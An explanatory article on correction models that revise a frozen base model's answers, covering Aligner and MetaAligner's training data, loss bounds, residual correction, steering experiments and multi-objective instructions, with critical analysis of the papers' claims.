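# Correction models: small language models that revise the answers of a frozen base model

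## What is a correction model, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A correction model, or corrector, is a language model that reads a question and another model's answer, then writes a revised answer. The model that wrote the first answer is called the base model. It stays unchanged and is usually larger than the corrector. The base model's answer is called the draft, and the revised answer is called the correction. The user sees only the correction.

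*Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024), one of the two works that define the approach, gives a mild example. An angry parent writes that they had forbidden their daughter to watch YouTube and then caught her watching videos on her tablet. The base model, Alpaca-7B (7B stands for seven billion parameters), answers in one 13-word sentence that the parent should take the tablet away as a consequence. The corrector, Aligner-7B, receives the parent's message and this draft, and writes a 95-word correction. The correction acknowledges the parent's anger, advises discussing the rules instead of confiscating the tablet, and proposes a system in which the girl can earn back her privileges, which is slightly inconsistent with the advice not to remove them. Some corrections stay closer to the draft. When another user was proud of a home-made shelf, a larger version of the corrector copied the draft's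 first three sentences word for word and rewrote only the rest.

### How a model writes, and how developers change it

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the question and everything written so far. The software picks one token, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer y to a question x is therefore a product over its tokens:

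p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The model calculates these probabilities using billions of stored numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights, but a frozen model's weights are kept fixed, so the same input always gives the same probabilities.

The simplest way to change a model's behaviour is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect questions with answers they consider good and adjust the model's weights to make those answers more probable. They do this by minimising the average of −log p(y | x) over the collection, where x is a question and y is its answer.

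Good answers take a lot of work to write, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer. Two answers to the same question, with a label for the better one, make a preference pair. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these pairs in two stages. Developers first train a reward model, which gives any answer a score r. *MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ is σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. In the second stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to raise the scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference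 optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. It raises the probability of the better answer in each pair relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.

SFT, RLHF and DPO each produce new weights for one particular model. A newer base model has different weights and often a different architecture, so the optimisation has to run again from the start, although the old preference pairs may still be usable. Yang and colleagues give this repetition as one of their two main complaints about existing methods, because base models keep growing and their makers replace them quickly.

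Many users cannot fine-tune the base model because they reach it through an API, a service that takes in a question and returns text, while the weights stay on the provider's machines. Fine-tuning methods that train only a small number of added parameters do not help, because they still require loading the full model and passing the training signal back through it (Vernikos, Bražinskas and colleagues, 2023, *Small Language Models Improve Giants by Rewriting Their Outputs*).

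Some providers have let API customers fine-tune models through a hosted service, in which the customer uploads examples and the provider does the training. OpenAI is phasing out its self-serve version. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations new to the service lost access on 7 May 2026, and the remaining active customers can start no new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already tuned will run only until OpenAI retires the underlying base model. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4, for instance, are due to shut down on 23 October 2026. Even with hosted fine-tuning, then, customers have to repeat the work when the base model is replaced. A customer who owns a corrector can keep it when the base model changes, but has to test whether it still helps the new one.

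### Weights, tokens or finished text

Someone who wants different answers from a model can intervene in its weights, in its choice of each token, or in its finished text.

SFT, RLHF and DPO change a model's weights. After training, the changed model takes no more compute to run than the original, which is an advantage over the other methods in this field.

Decoding-time methods change how tokens are chosen without changing the base model's weights. At each step, a second model or a classifier alters the base model's next-token probabilities before the software picks a token. These methods need access to the probabilities, and some also need the model's internal state. Ji and colleagues raise this objection to inference-time policy adapters, which multiply the base model's next-token probabilities by those of a small trained model and so can't be used with an API that returns only text.

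Correction models work mainly on the finished text. They need only the question and the base model's draft, so they can be used even when the base model is available only through an API. However, a second model must run for every answer, which makes the user wait longer. The corrector also has no access to alternatives the base model came close to generating. If the draft leaves out a fact, the corrector must supply it from its own knowledge, which is usually more limited.

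Anyone can also reword the prompt, but this gives inconsistent results. Vernikos and colleagues gave PaLM, a 62-billion-parameter model, the same grammar-correction task with three different sets of worked examples in the prompt. Its F0.5 score, which weights precision above recall, ranged from 56.2 to 59.9. When a corrector revised PaLM's answers, the scores ranged from 62.3 to 62.9.

### From translation to alignment

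The idea is older than large language models. Machine translation used to depend on people who corrected the output by hand, and developers automated parts of that work by improving one translation system at a time. In 1994, Knight and Chander's *Automated Postediting of Documents* proposed detachable modules that would correct the output of any system without using its internals. They built one to choose between "the" and "a" or "an" in English text, which is hard when translating from Japanese because Japanese has no articles. The module learned from 400,000 noun phrases in the *Wall Street Journal* and chose correctly 78% of the time, compared with 67% for always guessing "the" and 83 to 88% for people who saw the same few words of context.

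Automatic post-editing later settled on training data very close to what correctors use today. *CUNI System for WMT16 Automatic Post-Editing and Multimodal Translation Tasks* (2016) reports on a system trained on 12,000 triplets, each with a source sentence, its machine translation and a human-corrected version. Replacing the source sentence with a question gives a correction triple of question, draft and better answer. *Automatic Post-Editing for Machine Translation* (Chatterjee, 2019) describes post-editing as useful chiefly when people cannot access the translation system to improve it, a motive that correction models share. It already lists over-correction among the problems specific to the task.

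Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct*, carried the scheme over to general language models. Despite the title, their corrector is a separately trained model. The base model and the corrector together define a new distribution over answers,

p(y | x) = Σ p_base(d | x) × p_corr(y | d, x),

where the sum runs over all possible drafts d. In practice the software samples one draft and corrects it, up to several times in a row.

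They had no human repairs to learn from, so they made their own training pairs. The base model writes many answers to each prompt, and an automatic measure v scores each one, for example 1 for a program that prints the right result and 0 for one that does not. Any two answers to the same prompt with different scores form a pair, the worse one as draft and the better one as target. Training draws a pair (y, y′) with a weight proportional to

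exp(α · [v(y′) − v(y)] + β · s(y, y′)),

where s measures how similar the two texts are. The term with α favours large improvements and the term with β favours small edits. The corrector's own outputs then join the pool and the cycle repeats. Which way the pairs point matters a good deal: on one set of arithmetic problems, accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when the pairs no longer had to run from worse to better.

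In one example, a problem asks how many hours Jennifer spends grooming two dogs over 30 days, at 20 minutes per dog per day. The draft program multiplies the numbers and prints the answer in minutes, and the corrector adds a line that divides by 60. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a 1.3-billion-parameter corrector raised the accuracy of a base model of the same size from 8.6% to 21.3%. The same corrector raised the accuracy of a much larger model, an instruction-tuned GPT-3, from 36.8% to 45.0%. The GPT-3 result overstates the method's benefit, because the corrector revised only the wrong drafts, and identifying those requires an answer key.

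Their experiment on toxic language compares all three places of intervention. The base model, GPT-2 Large, continued each of 10,000 harmless prompts 25 times, and an automated scorer, Perspective API, rated the continuations for toxicity. The table shows the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation and the perplexity of the text, which measures how poorly a language model predicts it. Lower perplexity suggests more fluent writing.

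| Where the method acts | Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | GPT-2 Large alone | 52.0% | 11.3 |
| Choice of tokens | PPLM | 51.8% | 32.6 |
| Choice of tokens | GeDi | 21.7% | 43.4 |
| Choice of tokens | DExperts | 12.8% | 25.2 |
| Weights | DAPT (further training on selected text) | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| Weights | PPO (reinforcement learning) | 4.4% | 14.3 |
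| Weights | Quark (reinforcement learning) | 3.5% | 12.5 |
| Finished text | Corrector of Welleck and colleagues | 2.6% | 11.8 |

The corrector performs best, though its lead over reinforcement learning is narrow. It was as large as the base model and had up to three attempts at each text. Perspective API, which scored the results, also supplied the corrector's training signal, so the corrector may partly have learned what the API fails to detect. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that revising finished text is inherently the weaker option.

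Vernikos and colleagues used a smaller corrector and gave it more input. Their base model, PaLM, writes five candidate answers to each input. The corrector, which has 250 million parameters and is about 250 times smaller than PaLM, reads the input and all five candidates and learns from ordinary task data to write the reference answer. It does more than select the best response, which is how Ji and colleagues later described it. On a task that turns restaurant data into sentences, the corrector scored 45.6 on ROUGE-2, a measure of shared word pairs. Always choosing the candidate closest to the reference scored only 37.1, so the corrector must have been rewriting.

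Nearly all of that improvement over PaLM's own 35.1 came from the training data, since the same small model, trained on the same restaurant data but shown none of PaLM's drafts, reached 45.3. The drafts added very little. On news summaries they did slight harm (16.5 with them, 17.0 without), which the authors attribute to the drafts' poor quality. Grammar correction gave the most encouraging result: PaLM scored 59.9, the small model alone 59.4, and the two together 62.5. But when the same corrector was applied to a 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which scored 65.4 unaided, the score fell to 65.2. A corrector is useful when it and the base model each have information the other lacks, and this can stop being true as base models improve.

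*Aligner*, published in February 2024, applied the technique to alignment, which means making a model behave as people intend. The corrector now improves open-ended qualities (helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty) and receives a single draft. Most of its training triples come from people and stronger models revising drafts. Ji and colleagues argue that a small model can do this because improving an existing answer is easier than writing one from scratch. *MetaAligner*, published in March 2024, let users choose which qualities the correction should improve.

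### Additional objectives, and why they conflict

An objective is a quality that an answer should have. Helpfulness and harmlessness are the two standard objectives, but a comedy writer may want humour. A clinic may want answers that are correct, informative and professional in tone, which are the three objectives Yang and colleagues used for text about mental health. Additional objectives are those that someone wants beyond the ones the base model's makers trained into it.

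Some objectives support each other. For example, an incorrect answer is hardly informative. Others conflict, and Yang and colleagues give helpfulness and harmlessness as the typical case. Refusing to discuss the maximum dose of a painkiller reveals nothing that could hurt anyone, but it is useless to a nurse who needs to know it.

With several objectives, an answer has a list of scores, r₁ to r_N, instead of a single reward. The direct extension of RLHF gives each objective a weight ω, with the weights adding up to 1, and trains the model to raise the weighted sum ω₁r₁ + … + ω_N r_N. Suppose answer A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and answer B scores 0.5 and 0.8. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, A scores higher, 0.72 to 0.59. With the weights swapped, B scores higher, 0.71 to 0.48. Neither answer is better on both objectives, so the ranking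 depends on the weights, which the developer has to fix before training begins. Giving a user a different balance or adding an objective requires another round of training.

Yang and colleagues also criticize existing methods for this. Their corrector takes its objectives as sentences in the prompt, alongside the question and the draft, so a user can drop, add or reword objectives for each answer without retraining.

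## How does Aligner learn to correct an answer?

Aligner's objectives are the same for every user. Ji and colleagues built helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty into about 50,000 correction triples, from which the corrector learns them. Training is close to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so the corrector's behavior depends mostly on the triples.

### Where the triples come from

Ji and colleagues took their questions from several public collections, including Alpaca's training instructions, HH-RLHF (a preference dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness), and conversations posted on ShareGPT, a site for sharing chatbot transcripts. After removing duplicates, they had about 27,000 questions.

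Eight open models then wrote the drafts: Alpaca-7B, the team's two rebuilds of Alpaca on Llama2 (7B and 13B), Llama2-Chat in the same two sizes, and Vicuna in three sizes up to 33B. No model wrote more than about 17% of the drafts. The team wanted this mixture because a corrector trained on only one model's drafts may learn only that model's faults. An existing dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, already held suitable pairs of answers, but Alpaca-7B had written all of them. After filtering, 57,000 question-draft pairs remained, or roughly two drafts per question.

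GPT-4, human annotators and Llama2-70B-Chat divided the correcting between them.

| Who wrote the correction | Share of the 57,000 pairs | Task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56% | Remove harmful content with as few changes as possible |
| Human annotators | 35% | Write a harmless answer, then a helpful and harmless one |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | 9% | Same as GPT-4 |

The paper gives these shares as 43%, 27% and 7%. They add up to only 77% because they are percentages of the unfiltered collection. A final quality filter removed about one in eight corrected pairs, leaving the 50,000 triples. The team has also released a larger set of 100,000.

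The instructions to GPT-4 and Llama2-70B-Chat are narrower than the three objectives suggest. The model's role is that of an "answer editor" that neutralises harmful content, adds no outside information and leaves a harmless draft alone. Making the answer more helpful is not part of the instructions. The prompt's worked example does not follow these rules closely. In it, someone who was embarrassed in public asks how to do the same to others, and the draft first advises letting go and then lists petty forms of revenge. The sample correction removes the list, but it also replaces nearly everything else with new advice about self-confidence. According to the prompt, the model will also receive a set of rules and a critique of the draft, but the published template has places only for the question and the draft, so it is hard to tell what principles the annotating models worked from.

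Human annotators worked in two steps to separate harmlessness from helpfulness. They first wrote a harmless answer, then wrote the final correction while referring to the question, the draft and the harmless answer. Much of what Aligner learned about adding useful material probably comes from these corrections, a third of the data, though GPT-4 may also have added some despite its instructions. In Ji and colleagues' evaluation, the corrections as a group scored higher than the drafts on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

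If a draft answer already met the principles, it stayed in the training data as its own correction. Without these examples, the corrector would learn to change every answer.

*Aligners* (2024), a separate project with almost the same name, uses only training data generated by a prompted language model, with no human corrections. Its classifiers, called inspectors, detect misaligned answers and guide a group of correctors, whereas Aligner is a single model that must judge from the draft alone whether anything needs changing.

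It takes less work to build triples from an existing preference dataset, using the worse answer in each pair as the draft and the better one as the target. Ji and colleagues also trained correctors this way. However, the two answers in a preference pair are usually separate attempts at the question, so they may share little wording, and the corrector gets fewer examples of careful editing.

### Copying first, then correcting

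Ordinary supervised fine-tuning code can train a corrector with one line changed. The prompt usually contains only the question, but here it also includes the draft and a fixed instruction to edit the question-answer pair "to make it more helpful and harmless". The target is the correction. The instruction omits honesty, so the corrector can learn it only from the training triples of question, draft and correction. The corrector receives the draft as plain text and splits it into its own tokens, so it need not share a vocabulary with the base model.

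Training has two stages. In the first, the warm-up, the corrector learns to reproduce the draft it is given. In the second, it learns to produce the real corrections. The starting checkpoints are Gemma-2B, Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B. With the published settings, the second stage is a short run of roughly 590 updates, making three passes over the data with 256 triples per update.

Ji and colleagues call this strategy residual correction, after the residual networks common in image recognition. A block in a residual network computes

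output = x + F(x),

where x is its input and F(x) is a learned change. The input travels along a shortcut, so the block only has to learn the difference, and if no change is needed F(x) can be zero. The analogy describes the aim well, since Aligner should keep what is good in the draft and learn only the repair.

A residual block, however, has a built-in shortcut that works before any training. Aligner has no shortcut, so to keep a sentence it must reproduce it token by token, and it can make a mistake at any token. Warm-up tries to train Aligner to do this copying reliably. Residual networks also ease the vanishing gradient problem, in which the training signal fades as it passes back through many layers. That benefit doesn't apply to Aligner, because no training signal passes back from the corrector into the base model.

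To find out how much warm-up helps, the team trained correctors using 2%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the 50,000 training examples for copying. They applied the correctors to answers from GPT-4, Llama2-7B-Chat, Llama2-70B-Chat and Alpaca-7B on two sets of questions about harmful subjects, BeaverTails and HarmfulQA. The results are Elo ratings, which turn many pairwise comparisons into a single score, as in chess.

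Ji and colleagues conclude that warm-up improves the final corrector and that the benefit peaks at "10k to 50k". That range can't be right as printed, since the largest warm-up set held 25,000 examples. They probably meant 10% to 50%, but that covers three of the four amounts they tried, so it gives developers little guidance. They concede that the right share is hard to determine and would take more training runs to find.

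The effect of warm-up also looks modest. The graph's whole vertical axis covers about 200 Elo points, a gap at which the stronger side is expected to win about 76% of the time, and differences between the four base models account for some of that spread. A small effect would make sense because the triples already contain unchanged and partly copied drafts, so the corrector practices copying in the second stage anyway. Warm-up also adds training steps, which could explain some of the improvement.

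### The loss, and why it is an upper bound

Call the base model π and the corrector μ, as the paper does. Then π(d | x) is the probability that the base model answers question x with draft d, and μ(c | d, x) is the probability that the corrector turns this draft into correction c. The loss for one triple is

−log μ(c | d, x),

and training minimises its average over all triples.

As in ordinary SFT, this loss is a sum over the tokens of the correction. Once the corrector has started copying a sentence from the draft, the next token is easy to predict, so copied passages add little to the loss. Most of the loss comes from tokens where the correction differs from the draft, and these tokens change the weights most, so in this limited sense the corrector does learn the difference between the two texts.

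The loss concerns the corrector alone, but the user receives answers from two models in sequence. Ji and colleagues connect the two with a short derivation. The combined system π′ is the same sum over drafts that Welleck and colleagues used:

π′(c | x) = Σ π(dₖ | x) · μ(c | dₖ, x),

where dₖ runs over every draft the base model might write. Ideally, training would make good corrections probable under π′ by minimising −log π′(c | x). Nobody can calculate this directly, because the number of possible drafts is astronomical.

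Every term in the sum is a product of two probabilities, so none is negative. Dropping all the terms but one can therefore only make the total smaller. Keeping the term for the draft in the training triple gives

π′(c | x) ≥ π(d | x) · μ(c | d, x).

Taking logarithms preserves the inequality, and putting a minus sign on both sides reverses it:

−log π′(c | x) ≤ −log μ(c | d, x) − log π(d | x).

The left side is the loss that SFT would minimise if it could treat the two models as one, and the right side is an upper bound on that loss. The last term depends only on the frozen base model, so training the corrector can't change it. The rest of the right side is Aligner's loss, which is why training needs neither the base model's weights nor its probabilities.

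A toy case shows how much one term leaves out. Suppose the base model can write only two drafts, A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. The corrector turns A into the desired answer with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.9. The combined system then produces the desired answer with probability

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.35 + 0.27 = 0.62,

so the true loss is −ln 0.62 = 0.48. If the training triple contains draft A, the bound is −ln 0.35 = 1.05. Of this, 0.69 comes from the corrector and 0.36 from the base model.

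### What the bound leaves open

Lowering an upper bound does not always lower the quantity it bounds. Suppose further training on draft A raises the corrector's probability of success on that draft from 0.5 to 0.6 but, as a side effect, cuts it on draft B from 0.9 to 0.5. The bound falls from 1.05 to 0.87, but the combined system's probability of giving the desired answer also falls, from 0.62 to 0.57, so the true loss rises from 0.48 to 0.56. Triples with drafts like B would counteract this, provided the training set contains some.

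The gap between the bound and the true loss equals −ln of the probability that the system started from draft A, given that it ended with the desired answer. In the toy case this probability is 0.35 / 0.62, or 0.56, so the gap is 0.57. The bound is close to the true loss only if the desired answer almost certainly came from draft A.

Long answers can make the bound very loose. For example, if a draft has 100 tokens, each with probability 0.8, the whole draft has a probability of about 2 in 10 billion, which adds 22.3 to the bound. If the corrector would reach the desired answer with probability 0.5 from any draft, the true loss is 0.69 while the bound is 23. The 22.3 does not affect training, because the corrector cannot change it. But a bound this loose gives very little information about how good the combined system is.

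Jensen's inequality gives a tighter upper bound on the true loss, which is the average of −log μ(c | d, x) over drafts sampled from the base model. In the toy case this average is 0.7 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 0.11 = 0.52, close to the true 0.48, and for long answers the large extra term disappears. Training with this bound would require sampling many drafts from the model whose answers the corrector will later revise, and training the corrector to reach the same good answer from all of them. Aligner's data contain only about two drafts per question, each with its own correction.

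Those drafts also come from Alpaca, Vicuna and Llama2 models, while a user might attach the corrector to GPT-4. The inequality holds for any base model, but that doesn't show that one training run is enough for all of them. GPT-4 may be extremely unlikely to write Alpaca's draft, which would make the bound almost useless, and the bound doesn't describe how the corrector will treat the drafts GPT-4 does write. Ji and colleagues therefore assume that corrections transfer to new base models, which only experiments can test.

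In the Aligner paper's data, Llama2-70B-Chat's drafts score higher for safety, on average, than the corrections in the training set. A corrector that had only learned to write answers like those corrections could make such drafts less safe. To avoid this, a corrector must learn when to leave a draft alone, which the derivation does not guarantee. The paper reports that harmlessness held steady for Llama2-70B-Chat.

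### Is correcting easier than answering?

The claim on which Ji and colleagues rest their small corrector, that improving an answer is easier than writing one, has to be true in one sense. The lowest average loss that any model can reach equals the uncertainty that remains about the target once the model has read its input. Extra input cannot increase that uncertainty:

H(c | x, d) ≤ H(c | x),

where H is the average uncertainty, or entropy. Aligner's annotators wrote each correction with the draft in front of them and often kept parts of it, so seeing the draft must help a great deal in predicting the correction. For a draft that needs no change, a corrector that recognises this can predict every token almost perfectly.

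But a corrector with a low loss can still produce a mediocre answer. If it copies the mediocre half of a draft, it predicts that half well without improving it. Someone choosing a method needs to know whether a given small model, trained on given data, produces better answers by correcting drafts than by writing answers directly.

The closest thing to a test is a comparison with SFT. The team fine-tuned Alpaca-7B on 50,000 examples and compared its answers with the original Alpaca-7B's answers after Aligner had corrected them. An early version of the paper reports Aligner's net win rate (wins minus losses, divided by all comparisons) on two question sets.

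| Question set | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| HarmfulQA | +23.1% | +0.4% |
| BeaverTails | +2.4% | +0.3% |

The published version keeps only the figures in the HarmfulQA row. The two methods score almost the same on three of the four measures, and the evidence for correction comes from helpfulness on one question set.

Even that difference is hard to interpret. Alpaca-7B is based on the first Llama model, while every version of Aligner is based on the newer Llama2 or Gemma. The corrected answers also came from two models working in sequence, while the SFT answers came from one.

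The training settings differed as well. The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each update, was 0.00002 for Aligner and 0.000001 for the SFT model. The SFT model's updates were 20 times smaller, and its smaller batches gave it only about twice as many of them. A low rate is reasonable for a model that has already been fine-tuned, but this one may have left the SFT model little changed. Part of Aligner's lead could come from its larger updates.

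A clean test of whether the draft helps would train two copies of the same checkpoint with the same settings and target answers, giving one copy the question and the draft and the other only the question. Vernikos and colleagues ran this kind of control on restaurant descriptions and news summaries and found that the drafts were of little or no use. But the reference answers in their tasks were not derived from the drafts, so the result may not carry over to Aligner.

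Whether correcting an answer is easier than writing one probably depends on what is wrong with it. Removing an insult or adding a sentence of sympathy takes little knowledge, and a 7B model can do either to a much larger model's draft. Finding the error in a long proof may be as hard as writing the proof. The scores are consistent with this. With GPT-4 as the base model, Aligner-7B raised accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems by only 0.11%, far less than it improved the tone of answers to emotional messages. Much alignment work involves the easier kind of correction, which may be why the claim that correcting is easier looks stronger there than it would in general.

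### How the corrector sets the size of an edit

Aligner's corrections range from light edits to complete replacements. When a user demanded a social security number to steal the owner's identity, Llama2-70B-Chat refused. Aligner-7B kept the refusal word for word, cut a rebuke about offensive language and added advice on protecting one's accounts. When another user asked for physical ways to traumatise someone without being arrested, Alpaca-7B listed slapping, biting and kicking. Aligner replaced the entire answer with advice to talk to the person instead.

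Ji and colleagues looked inside the 7B corrector for what controls how much it changes an answer. They used representation engineering, a family of methods for finding directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to a behaviour. As the model writes, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They tried to find one direction in that space that separates correcting from copying.

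The team first let the corrector write corrections for a set of questions and drafts. They then fed each question and draft back in, followed by the opening tokens of an answer, in two versions. In one the answer began like the correction, and in the other it began like the draft, as if the corrector were copying. They repeated this for openings of increasing length and recorded the hidden states. (The printed formulas have the two labels the wrong way round, apparently by mistake.)

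Subtracting one version's hidden states from the other's gave a large set of differences. The team normalised these and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. They took this as the correction direction, V. To measure how active it is at layer l when the corrector writes token k, they multiplied the hidden state by V:

r(l, k) = h(l, k) · V.

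A high value means that the hidden state lies far along the correction direction.

They plotted these values for the first 20 tokens of two answers, one in which the corrector made changes and one in which it mostly copied the draft. The plots differed mainly in the early layers. Ji and colleagues infer that the early layers determine how much to change, depending on the quality of the draft, and that the middle and late layers make the changes.

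Two examples are weak evidence about where the amount of correction is set. The two answers also contained different words, and early layers tend to reflect which words are present, so some of the difference in activity might have nothing to do with correction. A better test would be to change the activity of the early layers alone, and then of the late layers alone.

The next experiment gives stronger evidence, because it intervened in the model instead of only observing it. While the corrector was writing, the team added a multiple of V to its hidden states:

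h′ = h + αV,

with α ranging from about −1 to 0.5. They measured the effect with the Levenshtein ratio. This counts the fewest tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the correction, then divides by the length of the draft. An exact copy scores 0. The average ratio rose almost in a straight line as α increased. The line's R² was about 0.93, which means that it accounted for 93% of the variation in the averages. At one end the corrector mostly copied, and at the other it changed far more than usual.

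So the direction affects how much the corrector rewrites, and the effect is gradual, which fits the claim that the corrector does not simply choose between copying and correcting. But the measure is very sensitive to length. Turning one text into another never takes more edits than the longer text has tokens, so the ratio can exceed 1 only if the correction is longer than the draft. The graph reaches about 4, where the corrections must be, on average, at least four times as long as the drafts. The angry parent's 13-word draft, which became a 95-word correction, would score at least 6.3 if counted in words. At the upper end, V may therefore partly be a direction for writing longer answers.

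The experiment also measured only how far the text changed. Ji and colleagues do not report whether answers became more helpful or less harmful as α rose. If answers did improve, the owner of a corrector could lower α for base models whose drafts are already good and raise it for weaker ones, without retraining.

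## How can one corrector serve several objectives?

Aligner uses the same instruction for every draft, and all its training examples aim at the same mixture of qualities. It isn't trained to follow a request for a funnier answer, or for one that is safer but otherwise unchanged. MetaAligner, by Yang and colleagues, also pairs a frozen base model with a separate corrector, but varies the instruction between training examples. Each training prompt names the objectives on which the target answer is better than the draft. The corrector should learn which kinds of change go with each objective, so that users can request objectives by name.

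They trained separate correctors on three datasets. A single corrector therefore covers three or four objectives, not all nine that appear in the data.

### From preference pairs to instructions

The raw material is preference pairs with a label for each objective instead of one overall label. The labels come from very different sources.

| Dataset | Objectives | Source of the labels | Contrasting examples | Tied examples |
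|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (conversations) | Harmlessness, helpfulness, humour | Three open-source scoring models | 262,719 | 16,502 |
| UltraFeedback (general questions) | Instruction following, honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness | GPT-4 | 252,934 | 82,023 |
| IMHI (posts about mental health) | Correctness, informativeness, professionalism | Doctoral students in psychology | 5,304 | 3,374 |

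The last two columns count the training examples that Yang and colleagues' algorithm makes from the pairs. For each pair, it sorts the objectives into those on which answer 1 wins, those on which it loses and those on which the answers tie. Every group that is not empty becomes one training example:

- For the objectives on which answer 1 wins, answer 2 is the draft and answer 1 the target. The prompt contains an instruction to improve the draft on these objectives.
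- For the objectives on which answer 1 loses, the two answers swap places and the instruction stays the same.
- For the objectives on which they tie, answer 2 is the draft and answer 1 the target, with an instruction to make the draft "equal" on these objectives.

The prompt gives each objective as a name and a one-sentence description. A humorous response, for instance, "should be cheerful and amusing". The algorithm shuffles the descriptions, so their order doesn't indicate which objective is most important.

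Yang and colleagues work through a conversation from HH-RLHF. A user has asked about cool countries to visit in Asia, received several suggestions, and now asks which one the assistant likes. Answer 1 names Kolkata, or maybe Xi'an "because it's just a cool place to visit". Answer 2 names Thailand and Japan, for their strong culture and unique history. The scoring models rate the answers as follows.

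| Objective | Answer 1 (Kolkata) | Answer 2 (Thailand and Japan) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.12 | 0.37 | Answer 2 |
| Harmlessness | 2.15 | 2.17 | Answer 2 |
| Humour | 0.43 | 0.29 | Answer 1 |

This pair yields two examples. In one, the prompt lists harmlessness and helpfulness, and the corrector has to turn the Kolkata answer into the Thailand answer. In the other, the prompt lists only humour, and the corrector has to do the reverse. The pair has no ties, so it adds nothing to the tied examples. With a single overall label, it would have supplied only one example.

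### What the labels leave out

The algorithm keeps the direction of each difference but not its size. The Thailand answer leads by 0.25 on helpfulness and by only 0.02 on harmlessness, yet the prompt lists the two objectives on equal terms. Under the Bradley–Terry model that Yang and colleagues assume, a lead of 0.02 means that people would prefer this answer for its harmlessness only 50.5% of the time. Neither answer contains anything harmful, so anything the corrector learns about harmlessness from this example is probably wrong.

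Such errors should partly cancel out over hundreds of thousands of examples, but they may be common. HH-RLHF has about 160,000 pairs, and the algorithm made about 293,000 contrasting examples from them, including the validation and test sets. In most pairs, then, each answer won on at least one objective. Some of these splits reflect real conflicts between objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. But if coin tosses had decided all three labels, three-quarters of the pairs would also have split, so the counts alone don't show how many splits are noise. Treating small gaps as ties would be an easy remedy.

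How the corrector interprets an objective depends on the labels as well as the description. In the mental-health data, the description of professionalism mentions only evidence of high quality and reliability, but the annotators worked from a list of symptoms ranked by how critical they are, with suicidal thoughts at the top. An explanation scored 0 if it missed the critical symptoms and 3 if it cited all the related evidence in the post. The corrector is not given this list, but it learns from the labels to favour answers that follow it. Rewriting the description may therefore change the corrector's behaviour less than a user expects. Yang and colleagues say that users can reword descriptions freely, but they report no experiment on rewording a familiar one.

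The pairs also teach the meaning of each objective's name indirectly. Within a pair, a draft always has the same target, whichever objectives the prompt lists. HH-RLHF has one pair per question, so the corrector is never trained to revise the Thailand answer one way for humour and another way for helpfulness. It has to learn the difference from examples about unrelated questions. The other two datasets are better for this because they have several answers per question. IMHI has four, which gives each draft up to three different targets.

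The prompt lists every objective on which the target beats the draft, so on any objective left out, the target is at best equal to the draft and often worse. When the prompt for the Thailand answer lists only humour, the target scores lower than the draft on both helpfulness and harmlessness. A corrector that learned this pattern well could make answers worse on unlisted objectives to improve the listed ones, so a user who leaves harmlessness off the list might get an answer that is less harmless than the draft.

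### The loss and the three training stages

The loss is Aligner's with a longer prompt. Let x be the question, d the draft, c the target correction, O the list of descriptions and t the instruction to make the draft better or equal. If δ is the corrector, training minimises the average of

−log δ(c | x, d, O, t).

Yang and colleagues derive this from an equation for the combined system, their equation 4. In the notation used here, it is

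π\*(c | x) = δ(c | x, d, O, t) · π(d | x),

where π is the base model. The left side stands for the probability that a user receives correction c, but the right side is the probability that the base model writes one particular draft and the corrector then turns it into c. The correct expression is the sum over all possible drafts that Ji and colleagues use. In the earlier toy case, the single product gives 0.35 and the sum 0.62. The slip doesn't affect training, but it makes an upper bound on the combined system's loss look like the loss itself.

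Training has three stages, each starting from the corrector that the previous one produced:

1. In the warm-up, the corrector learns to copy. Yang and colleagues take a random sample of the tied examples and replace each target with the draft.
2. In the equal-preference stage, it trains on the tied examples with their real targets, which are different texts of the same standard on the listed objectives.
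3. In the contrasting stage, it trains on the examples in which the target beats the draft.

The second stage is new. Most preference methods discard ties, but Yang and colleagues argue that ties help show what each objective consists of. If two differently worded answers are equally honest, the differences between them presumably don't matter for honesty. The benefit must be indirect, though, because users want better answers and never need to ask for one that is only as good as the draft.

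To test the first two stages, the researchers removed each one separately from the 7B corrector and had the corrector revise drafts by Llama2-7B-Chat. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the correction to the dataset's reference answer, averaged over the objectives.

| Training | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| All three stages | 80.8% | 49.8% |
| Without the warm-up | 80.0% | 49.3% |
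| Without the equal-preference stage | 77.3% | 46.3% |

The figures show a considerable contribution only from the equal-preference stage, although Yang and colleagues say that both stages contribute considerably. Removing the equal-preference stage lowered the score on all seven objectives. Removing the warm-up lowered scores by less than a point, and the score for truthfulness rose very slightly. The full corrector's scores on individual objectives are all multiples of a half or a third of a percentage point, which suggests a test of a few hundred questions. With 300 questions, chance alone would typically move a score near 50% by about three points.

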